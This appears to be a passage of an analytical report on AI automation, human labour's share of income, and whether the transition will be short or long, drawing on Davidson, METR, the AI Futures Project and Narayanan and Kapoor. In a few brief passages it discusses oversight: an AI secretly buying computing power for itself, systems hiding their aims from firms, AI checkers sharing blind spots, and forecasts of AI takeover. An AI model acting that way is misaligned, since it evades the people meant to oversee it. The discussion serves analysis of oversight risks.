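Here Y is total output, *a* is the share of tasks that machines do, X is the output in each of those tasks, and H is the output in each task that people still do. If X and H are both 1, Y is 1. As the machines improve without limit, a/X approaches zero and Y approaches H/(1 − a). With H still at 1, output cannot go above 2 if half the tasks are automated, 10 if 90% are, or 100 if 99% are.

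The formula is a special case of the model in Jones and Tonetti (2026), *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, which calls the tasks that hold back everything else "weak links". Software gives a real example. Conversable Economist (2026), summarising a journal article by the economist Charles Jones, notes that software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so even unlimited free software would raise output only modestly. With *a* at 2%, the formula gives a gain of about 2%.

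It also gives people's share of income, (1 − a)Y/H, if the income from each task equals what the task adds to output. In the table, H is 1 and machines are assumed to be a thousand times as productive in each task they take over.

| Tasks automated | Total output | People's share of income | People's total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 99.9% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 99% | 9.8 |
| 99% | 91 | 91% | 83 |
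| 99.9% | 500 | 50% | 250 |
| 99.99% | 909 | 9% | 83 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0% | 0 |

Automated work becomes so plentiful that a little more of it is worth almost nothing, and nearly all the income goes to the scarce human tasks. When the last of those tasks are automated, people's income collapses. The zero in the last row is too low, because people could still compete with the machines, but like the clerk they would earn only about what the machines' time costs. Labour's share of income would therefore give very little warning until automation was almost complete.

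The table hides a serious problem for most workers. It holds H fixed, so people who lose their tasks don't help with the ones that remain. At 90% automation, 99% of income goes to the people doing the last tenth of the tasks, who may be a tenth of the original workforce. Trammell and Korinek instead let everyone move into the remaining tasks, which raises the limits on output from 2, 10 and 100 to 4, 100 and 10,000. But human work is also less scarce, so people's share of income falls sooner. At 99% automation, with machines as productive as in the table, their share is 9% instead of 91%.

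Both versions depend heavily on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, which economists call the *elasticity of substitution*. The formula assumes an elasticity of 0.5. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, and that was half of all inputs, the formula would allow GDP to double. In Jones's illustration of this case, GDP rises by only 19%, which implies an elasticity of 0.2. At that value, automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by at most 1.8, and automating 99% by at most 3.2. Nobody knows the right value for an economy full of capable AI, so these limits are not forecasts.

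The formula also doesn't specify how long people will remain a bottleneck, which depends on how fast *a* rises. Jones and Tonetti estimated this from US economic history. In their preliminary simulation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, but explodes around 2060 if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry. In both cases automation produces ideas that speed up further automation, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

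Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks this model leaves out much of what is new about AI. It spreads innovation across all tasks, whereas firms would have strong reasons to focus on the bottlenecks. In the table, those reasons could be very strong, since going from 99% to 99.9% automation raises output more than fivefold. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, since their number can grow with investment and relieve the shortage of human labour. He admits that proposing such changes is much easier than modelling them. A large reward for automating a task also doesn't make it possible, because the tasks left until last may be the hardest.

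Physical work is one obvious place where humans may still add something. Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, expect AI to take over work done purely with information, while work that needs a body holds back growth. As people leave offices for physical jobs, their wages may first rise, because cheap intelligence makes physical work more valuable, and then fall as too many workers share too little equipment. One reader objected that AI could design robots and the factories to build them. If so, physical work would hold back growth only until there are enough robots.

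Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that the same bottlenecks that delay AI's benefits may bring its risks forward, because damage to one weak link can harm the whole chain. An AI could therefore be able to cripple an economy years before it could run one. Jones gives the example of someone using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

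### Who checks the work

Many people expect checking to be the human task that lasts. In a "human in the loop" arrangement, people tell AI what they want and approve what it produces. Catalini and colleagues argue that this arrangement undermines itself, though they agree that human checking will be what limits growth.

They argue that the cost of having AI do a job falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking the job, which depends on human time and experience, falls much more slowly. A growing amount of work therefore becomes cheap to do but too expensive to check. Firms have a reason to use AI for this work anyway, since they keep the profits while other people bear much of the risk.

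Meanwhile, the supply of good checkers shrinks. People become experts by doing routine work when they are young, so automating that work leaves fewer experts for later. Existing experts also help to replace themselves when they turn what they know into training data. Catalini and colleagues warn that if AI does the checking instead, it will tend to have the same blind spots as the system it checks.

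The loss of junior jobs matters only if the transition is long. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. Even if AI caused all of it, today's senior engineers would still be working in five years, and a shortage of them would become serious only when they retired. The loss would hardly matter in a three-year transition. The transfer of experts' knowledge into training data could happen much faster, although experts who notice this may withhold some of what they know.

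Checking doesn't always depend on scarce human time. A computer can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, so a person needs to check only that it proves the right thing. Catalini and colleagues themselves hope for tools that condense an AI system's behaviour into signals an expert can read, and for simulated practice that trains experts faster. They also want AI that falls back on safe behaviour when supervision lapses. Their prediction is strongest for work whose results take years to appear, such as a corporate strategy, because none of these methods would quickly show whether the AI had done well.

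The risk of letting AI check AI depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose a system makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 jobs. A checker that catches 90% of them leaves ten. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes and catches only 20%, it leaves 80, which is still an improvement. The danger is that the company believes only ten remain and gives the system more important work. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and an agent from a different model family audited samples of their work. The auditor mostly agreed with them, but Vaccaro and colleagues caution that agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since models from different families may make similar errors. Their human audits covered only 30 papers at each stage.

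The most doubtful premise is that a human check improves the work at all. In the experiments on teams, human involvement usually made the result worse when AI was the better decision-maker. A firm that saw this in its own records would have a good commercial reason to stop checking, even if checking were free.

Those experiments, however, scored answers to questions the researchers could already answer. They did not test whether a person could catch an AI system pursuing goals that its owners would reject. A check that spoils one purchase in a hundred could still be worth having if it also stopped the system from secretly buying computing power for itself. Competition alone won't preserve such checks, because the firm pays for the spoiled purchases while most of the benefit goes to everyone else. A law could require them, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the person signing still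 understood the work. The pump company might employ a human approver for decades after she had stopped understanding the purchases she approved.

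## The case for a short transition

People keep their leverage as long as production requires work that AI cannot do. Those who expect a short transition think such work will run out within a few years, and they give five main reasons. AI that can do every cognitive task may be only slightly harder to build than AI that can do a fifth of them. AI will take over AI research before most other work, which will speed up progress during the transition. Companies can copy a capable AI worker as fast as they can get chips. Firms may replace whole jobs at once instead of automating them piece by piece, which is slow. Finally, firms that keep a slow human step will lose to competitors.

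### From a fifth of the work to all of it

In 2023 Tom Davidson built a quantitative model of the growth of AI's abilities. It ranks AI systems by *effective compute*, the amount of computation used to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the computation doubles the effective compute. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He was very unsure of this number and gave a range of 10 times to a billion times.

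One argument for a small gap compares humans with chimpanzees. Davidson suggested that chimpanzees might be unable to do a fifth of human tasks even if they had been optimised for them, yet the human brain has only about three times as many synapses. Training data for language models usually grows in proportion to model size, so a model three times as large needs about three times as much data and about ten times as much computation. On this comparison, moving from AI that does a fifth of the work to AI that does all of it could take about ten times as much training computation.

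The comparison treats intelligence as a single quantity, but AI is much better at some tasks than at others. Davidson projected that language models would solve some tests with about 10,000 times less training computation than others, and he expected the tasks of a whole economy to vary more than test questions do. AI learns most easily where there are plenty of examples, where results come quickly and are easy to check, and where mistakes do little harm. Much of the pump company's bookkeeping fits that description, but deciding which pump to develop for the next decade does not.

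The length of the passage depends on the gap and on how fast effective compute grows:

years = log(gap) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Davidson thought growth would probably be more than fivefold a year by then, and could be 100-fold. If the rate is steady, the formula gives these lengths in years.

| Gap in effective compute | 5 times a year | 10 times a year | 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
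| 10,000 times (best guess) | 5.7 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 billion times | 12.9 | 9 | 4.5 |

When he wrote, algorithms were doubling in efficiency every 10 months by one estimate, and the amount of computation a dollar could buy was doubling every two and a half years. Together, these multiply effective computation per dollar by about 3 each year. Any faster growth had to come from higher spending or from AI helping with the research.

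Assuming that fully capable AI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in less than a year, a 50% chance that this would take less than three years, and an 80% chance that it would take less than ten. He also expected AI far better than people to follow within another year, unless people chose to slow down.

Those figures assumed that training fully capable AI would take about 10^36 operations with the algorithms of 2020, and he thought such AI unlikely before 2030. If training took only 10^31 operations, his probabilities rose to about 40% for under one year, 70% for under three and 90% for under ten. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected, so the second set probably better reflects what his model implies today.

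### AI that does AI research

Davidson expected AI to automate AI research sooner than other work, because laboratories have strong reasons to use their own systems there and regulation would hold them back less. He conservatively estimated that by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it would also have automated 20% of the tasks in AI research, making that research about 1.3 times as fast. His bolder guess was that it would have automated 40% of the research tasks, making the research 1.8 times as fast. In his simulations, the feedback from AI speeding up AI research shortened the whole transition by a factor of about two and a half.

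METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure this effect at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal data and interviews with staff. It relied partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR also wrote that it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, in a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

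METR acknowledged two weaknesses in the measurement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

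If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have more than doubled the pace of algorithmic improvement. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) attributes progress to better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra puts the necessary speedup in algorithms at 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

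Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' work and from experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments stays on its old path, researchers' work has to grow by the square of the gain in algorithms, so a gain of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much work. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more help every month. Cotra's final estimate is that researchers' work has to grow about 10 times. She compares this to a bubble in which each researcher gets ten days for every day outside, which is worth much more than ten times as many staff.

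In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported being about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. This matches Cotra's figure, but METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, and Cotra's estimate would change a lot if experiments mattered either more or less than researchers' work.

#### What could stop the feedback

An experiment that occupies a thousand chips for a week still takes a week if AI designs it in a minute. Under the bottleneck formula with an elasticity of 0.5, and with researchers' work and experiments each counting for half, unlimited AI labour could at most double the speed at which algorithms improve. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research uses a less restrictive formula, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adopts:

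software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With this formula, ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress even with no extra compute, and adding labour can raise progress without limit. Cotra's figures support a formula like this one. If algorithms are already improving two or three times as fast, either experiments limit progress less than the strict formula implies or Anthropic has been running many more of them.

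Tadepalli argues that more experiments explain part of the acceleration. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, because experiments use chips too. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra research compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, labour accounts for 55% of the gain if labour and compute grow in proportion, and 55% of 80% is 44%.

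This affects the length of the transition even if the company bought the chips because of AI. Progress that depends on AI labour alone could speed up within weeks, but progress that also needs new chips can go only as fast as the company can get them. Tadepalli concludes that rules limiting research compute would be more effective than METR's account suggests.

Diminishing returns could also stop the acceleration. Suppose a laboratory has a fixed number of chips, AI does all its research, and each doubling in the efficiency of its software lets it run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it needs only three quarters of the time. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes three and the one after that a little over two. An endless series of these doublings would take 16 months in total, though some physical limit would end it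 first. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the doublings take four months, then six, then nine, and progress slows despite the growing workforce. The argument for an explosion from software alone therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, and nobody has measured that for research done mostly by AI.

METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or compute would be a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in this conclusion.

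AI may also lack the judgement that research needs. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude can match or beat skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at judging which goals to pursue. Faster coding helps less if that judgement stays slow. METR's Thomas Kwa argues in a post on Anthropic's gains that work other than coding can cap the benefit, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. One reader commented that faster coding lets their company test more product ideas, but it finds good ones only about as often as before.

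### Forecasts that moved with the evidence

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has built the best-known forecasts of research feedback. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described AI automating its own development in 2027. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its medians, the dates by which it gave even odds, were somewhat later. At the end of 2025 it pushed its forecasts later, to the 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*.

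The forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. The table gives two members' median dates for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

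Kokotajlo (2026) gave faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete as one main reason for the April change. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at that time, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

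The date is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Surveys of Anthropic staff implied a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. In the same update, the group changed its full model so that a better algorithm takes effect only after someone trains a new AI system with it. This made the fastest takeoffs less likely.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. They calculated that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of so large an effect by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

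All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029, and the others had expected it later. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If it did, the growth in ability that Davidson measured would be over for office work in little more than a year.

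They checked the date in several ways. A straight-line extension of the recent rise in AI's "research taste" (its skill at choosing experiments) gave July or September 2027. Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does gave late 2027, and extending the trend in the uplift that employees reported gave mid-2028. None of these three calculations allows for AI speeding up the trend further. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median was February 2027.

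The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it appears, because most of the calculations depend on data from one company over a short period. The February 2027 date is especially doubtful. It comes from the fastest few runs of a model that had just failed badly, and the dates were later when the runs also had to match a slower pace in May 2026. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that there might be mistakes.

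Other forecasters moved in the same direction, though not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that Paul Christiano, long the best-known defender of gradual change, now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gives about a 6% chance that AI will be as capable by early 2027 as Anthropic had predicted, but considers that level plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. He thinks a rapid rise driven by software alone is likely, and calls the 2027 scenario aggressive but plausible. As he reads that scenario's argument, people without AI's help might need about five years to get from AI that can do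 all the coding to AI that can do all the research, but one year if AI made the work five times as fast. However, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate.

### Copies and chips

A human expert takes decades to raise and train. Once a company has trained an AI expert, it can run another copy as soon as it has the chips. It will already have many chips, because training the AI takes far more computing power than running a copy.

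In Davidson's rough example, a company trains fully capable AI with 10^32 operations over four months. A tenth of the same chips could then run about 100 million copies, each doing as much research per day as a person. In 2023, some 20,000 researchers were doubling the efficiency of AI software every two years, so each doubling took 40,000 years of work. If the next doubling were a hundred times harder, it would take 4 million years of work. The 100 million copies would finish in about two weeks if they could divide the work perfectly, and Davidson estimated about a month. But many copies would duplicate one another's work or wait for results, and a project whose steps must follow in order gains little from a larger staff.

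The same 100 million copies would be a small workforce for the world economy, which employs billions of people. Copying could therefore transform AI research while most office workers keep their jobs because there are too few chips to replace them. In Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, AI can *perform* a task when one system can do it, but can *automate* it only when there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it.

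The report estimates that chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain would rent for about $10 an hour, and that this price will probably fall, though heavy demand for AI workers could push it back up. The clerk can earn no more than the value of the AI time she saves, so her wage would follow the price of chips.

### Waiting to replace the whole job

Automating only part of a job is usually hard. The pump company's buyer knows which supplier was late last year, what the workshop needs next month and which invoice is in dispute, and each of her tasks draws on the others. To give AI half of her tasks, the company would have to write much of this down and divide the work differently. Firms have often taken decades to make such changes.

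Suppose the reorganisation costs $300,000 and saves $100,000 a year. If the managers expect that in two years AI will be able to do the buyer's whole job without any reorganisation, then by going ahead now they would save only $200,000 before then and lose $100,000 overall. So they wait, and almost none of the job is automated until AI replaces her completely.

Davidson thought this would narrow the gap between partial and full automation but not close it. The narrowing comes partly from his definitions, which count AI as able to do a task only if firms could profitably hand it over after less than a year of adjustment. A job that is too hard to split into separate tasks therefore doesn't count as something AI can do until AI can do nearly all of it, so the measured takeoff starts later and looks shorter.

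AI research is a counterexample to the idea that firms will wait to adopt AI. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the acceleration in research came from AI assisting people, with fully autonomous work still contributing less. An assistant that answers questions and writes code on request requires little reorganisation, so a firm can start using one today and still replace the whole job later. Waiting makes most sense where AI has to fit into old software and fixed procedures. Waiting also requires managers to trust a forecast that specialists revised by years within a few months.

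### Competition over slow human steps

Suppose the pump company takes a day to prepare a quotation and a manager takes another half-day to approve it, which is a third of the total time. When AI cuts the preparation to five minutes, her approval accounts for nearly all of the delay, and a rival that lets AI approve quotations too can reply to customers almost immediately. As AI improves, a firm gives up more speed by keeping a person in the process, even if she works as well as before.

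How much business a firm loses to a faster rival by keeping human approval depends on what its customers want. A customer who must wait six weeks for a pump gains little from receiving the quotation a few hours earlier, and may prefer a supplier whose prices a person has checked. A law that required human approval from every supplier would remove the rival's advantage. Competition shortens the transition most where speed decides who wins and no common authority can bind the competitors, as between states or between AI laboratories in different countries.

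Even laboratories that want to slow down face this problem. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. METR's measurements mostly cover the months before this appeal, so they cannot show whether it had any effect. But Anthropic said it removed evidence from METR's assessment because the information could speed up other developers, so it was clearly still concerned about its rivals. An agreement that bound all of them would relieve the pressure, and the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 is based on the assumption that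 they do not reach one.

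## The case for a long transition

Most of the evidence for a short transition concerns what AI can do, but organisations may keep people for years after AI could do their work. Rebuilding a firm is slow, the law holds somebody responsible for mistakes, workers resist, and managers hesitate to hand over decisions. Much of what a firm knows is also unwritten, and some customers want to deal with a person. A separate economic argument is that extra thinking is worth less and less while physical production stays scarce.

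### Electric motors in factories

The best-known precedent is the electrification of American factories. Before electrification, a steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts under the factory ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that the shafts turned all day no matter how few machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

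Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery a year later. At first, most owners only replaced the engine with an electric motor. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. Engineers later gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Eventually they put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts.

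The last step brought the largest gains. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that a factory without heavy shafts overhead could have lighter walls and a single storey. Machines could stand in the order that materials passed through them, and a crew could alter one department without stopping the others.

Electrifying American factories took almost half a century. The economic historian Paul David (1990) puts electric motors' share of factory mechanical drive at less than 5% in 1899. David and Wright put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. If it rose along a standard S-shaped curve through the 1899 and 1929 figures, it took about 30 years to go from 20% to 95%.

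Electric motors had little effect on factory productivity until the end of the transition. According to figures in Devine's article, output per hour of factory work rose 12% between 1909 and 1919 and 72% over the next ten years. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. A forecast based on the first 35 years of motors would have badly underestimated their effect over the next ten. The precedent therefore suggests a long delay followed by a decade of rapid change.

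Much of the delay came from old plants that still worked, since replacing them early did not pay. Another cause was that power from the regional utilities became much cheaper only after 1914–17. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, points to finance and infrastructure as reasons many manufacturers did not electrify despite large gains. The end of mass immigration from Europe also contributed to the surge of the 1920s, as did hourly pay in industry, which was 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years before.

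An AI assistant that drafts quotations for a person at the pump company to sign is like an electric motor turning a factory's old shafts. A company redesigned around AI might combine quoting, buying and scheduling in a single process that reprices every pump when the cost of steel changes. The AI doesn't come with that design, so the managers have to find out what works.

### AI as normal technology

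The fullest case for a long transition is in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable with electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have enormous effects, but over decades. They regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

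They divide AI's path from the laboratory to the economy into stages that move at different speeds. *Invention*, the development of new methods such as large language models, can be fast, and their argument would hold even if it became arbitrarily fast. But they suspect that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others, as the field neglected neural networks for decades.

*Application*, which they call innovation, turns methods into products that people can rely on. Its speed depends heavily on how much harm mistakes do. The program AlphaZero took only hours to learn to play chess better than any human, because losing a practice game harms no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. This took more than two decades, because each expansion put people at risk.

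*Adoption* is the decision to use a product. Its spread through society may require new habits, new kinds of organisation and new laws, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Slow adoption also slows application, because developers can't learn where a product fails until people use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI exactly what to do and supervising it, much as factory workers moved from manual work to running machines. They favor audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, strict limits on what each system can access, and automatic cut-offs. They prefer these controls to having a person approve every decision, which they think either becomes a formality or causes firms to lose out to less safe competitors.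 They think firms will mostly pay for these controls willingly, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

Supervisors who could stop the AI would have more influence than most employees have now, but there might be few of them. If one auditor can oversee the AI that replaced 200 buyers, a firm can keep control with a tiny staff. The commercial motive also gives firms little reason to check whether a system that works well is hiding its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although fear of a rival may be the strongest reason to hand decisions to AI early.

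#### Later statements and replies

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that AI brings benefits and risks when people deploy it, so people can intervene at many points between a new ability and its effects. They also distinguished offering a product from getting people to use it. A company can release a model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

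They at first dismissed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias. They now think it has a real cause, because new abilities reach everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that the essay barely mentions AI that improves itself, which he considers central to the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. In a footnote they granted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that self-improving AI would make this more likely, but they thought AI was nowhere near improving itself. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic makes that judgement harder to defend, although people there still got more from AI as an assistant than from AI working alone.

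Narayanan and Kapoor's answer about outside obstacles is weakest for AI research, where a laboratory doesn't have to win over customers or wait for other firms to reorganise. They could still be right about the rest of the economy.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that much of the error in forecasts comes from chance, which leaves little room to improve. Alexander replied that human abilities evolved on the savanna, with no pressure to forecast as well as possible. They responded that he had missed their point, which was about people equipped with tools, including AI. But AI could shorten the transition without outperforming anyone. If it equalled a good team of forecasters at a hundredth of the price, it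 could take most of their work.

Another critic asks what work will be left for human brains (*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*). When machines replaced muscle, people moved to work that needed thought, but machines are now learning to think. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will direct and supervise AI. That work also needs thought, so it will last only as long as people do it better than AI or others insist that a human do it.

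*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Narayanan and Kapoor explain its popularity differently, saying that people in charge of AI strategy in various industries told them it matched what they saw at work. Those people know the obstacles inside their firms well, but the AI they had used still needed a lot of help.

### What might keep people in their jobs

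Narayanan and Kapoor list malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices as overlapping safeguards in medicine. They distinguish doctors who use AI for dictation or a second opinion from doctors who let it decide. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better within five years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan points out that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. He adds that this doesn't seem to be due to any identified ability at which radiologists beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

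Liability could eventually encourage hospitals to use AI instead. If AI became clearly more accurate than radiologists, insurers might charge hospitals more for not using it, and patients might sue doctors who ignored it. Licensing is a more durable barrier, because removing it requires changing the law. But if the law requires only a radiologist's signature, one radiologist might sign for work that once occupied fifty.

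Davidson expects workers and organisations that face replacement to try to block AI. Professions are well placed to do so because they often help write the rules for their own work. However, lawyers who keep AI out of the courtroom cannot stop a client from using it to draft a contract at home. Voters are better placed than strikers to block AI because they can keep a law in place even if no employer needs their work. Old systems can also survive for a long time without anyone defending them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs.

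Caution about handing over decisions is often well founded. The software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Caution can also help a company commercially. In self-driving cars, the aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more careful competitor, Waymo.

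But people tend to become less cautious before the evidence justifies it. Suppose a manager at the pump company approves 500 AI quotations and never has to change one. She will probably stop reading them closely. If the AI makes a ruinous mistake once in 5,000 quotations, there is only about a 10% chance that a batch of 500 would include one.

Unwritten knowledge, such as the buyer's sense of which suppliers deliver late, is an obstacle that good intentions and good laws don't remove. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will have to learn this knowledge by doing the work, separately in each sector and sometimes in each organisation, partly because firms and regulators restrict data sharing. That could take years. Still, much of what the buyer knows has left traces in her e-mails and delivery records, and an AI that works beside her can note the rest as it comes up. The company can give what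 one copy learns to every other copy, whereas the buyer's successor would have to learn most of it again.

Finally, some customers will pay for a human to do the work. School districts that taught online during the Covid pandemic did significantly worse, which suggests that pupils need somebody in the room. Yet a school could keep its teachers and let AI plan the lessons, choose the exercises and mark the work. Parents would still see a human at the front of the class, and the number of teaching jobs would not change, but AI would be deciding what children learn.

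### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that AI's effect on output might level off even if every firm adopted it immediately. They divide the economy into intelligence, meaning tasks that people could do remotely, and physical production. Better plans reduce waste and keep machines busy, but even a perfect plan cannot get more out of a factory than its machines and materials allow.

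They combine the two in this formula:

Y = (τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, P is physical production, I is intelligence, and τ is the weight of physical production. The number ρ sets how easily physical production and intelligence can replace each other. If ρ is negative and P stays fixed, output can never exceed τ^(1/ρ) times P, however much intelligence AI supplies. The bottleneck formula has a similar ceiling.

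In the table, P is 1 and τ is 0.2, the value in Kording and Marinescu's main case. Output is 1 when I is 1. The elasticity of substitution, 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), is 0.6 in their main case, and they also try 0.5 and about 0.9.

| Elasticity | Output when I = 10 | I = 100 | I = 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| About 0.9 | 6.0 | 33 | 163 | About 10 million |

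In the middle row, the first tenfold increase in intelligence more than quadruples output, the second roughly doubles it, and the third adds about a fifth. Kording and Marinescu call these diminishing gains saturation. But at an elasticity of 0.9, the limit on output is so high that it hardly matters. Nobody has measured the right elasticity. They took 0.6 from research on how American manufacturers substitute machinery for labour, because they reasoned that machinery is more like physical production and labour more like intelligence.

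They support the idea with the record of earlier technology. Even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, computers and communications equipment added no more than about one percentage point a year to growth. This is evidence that cheap computation does not quickly transform an economy, but it is weaker evidence about AI that can replace an engineer, since engineers still had to decide what to do with the results from earlier computers.

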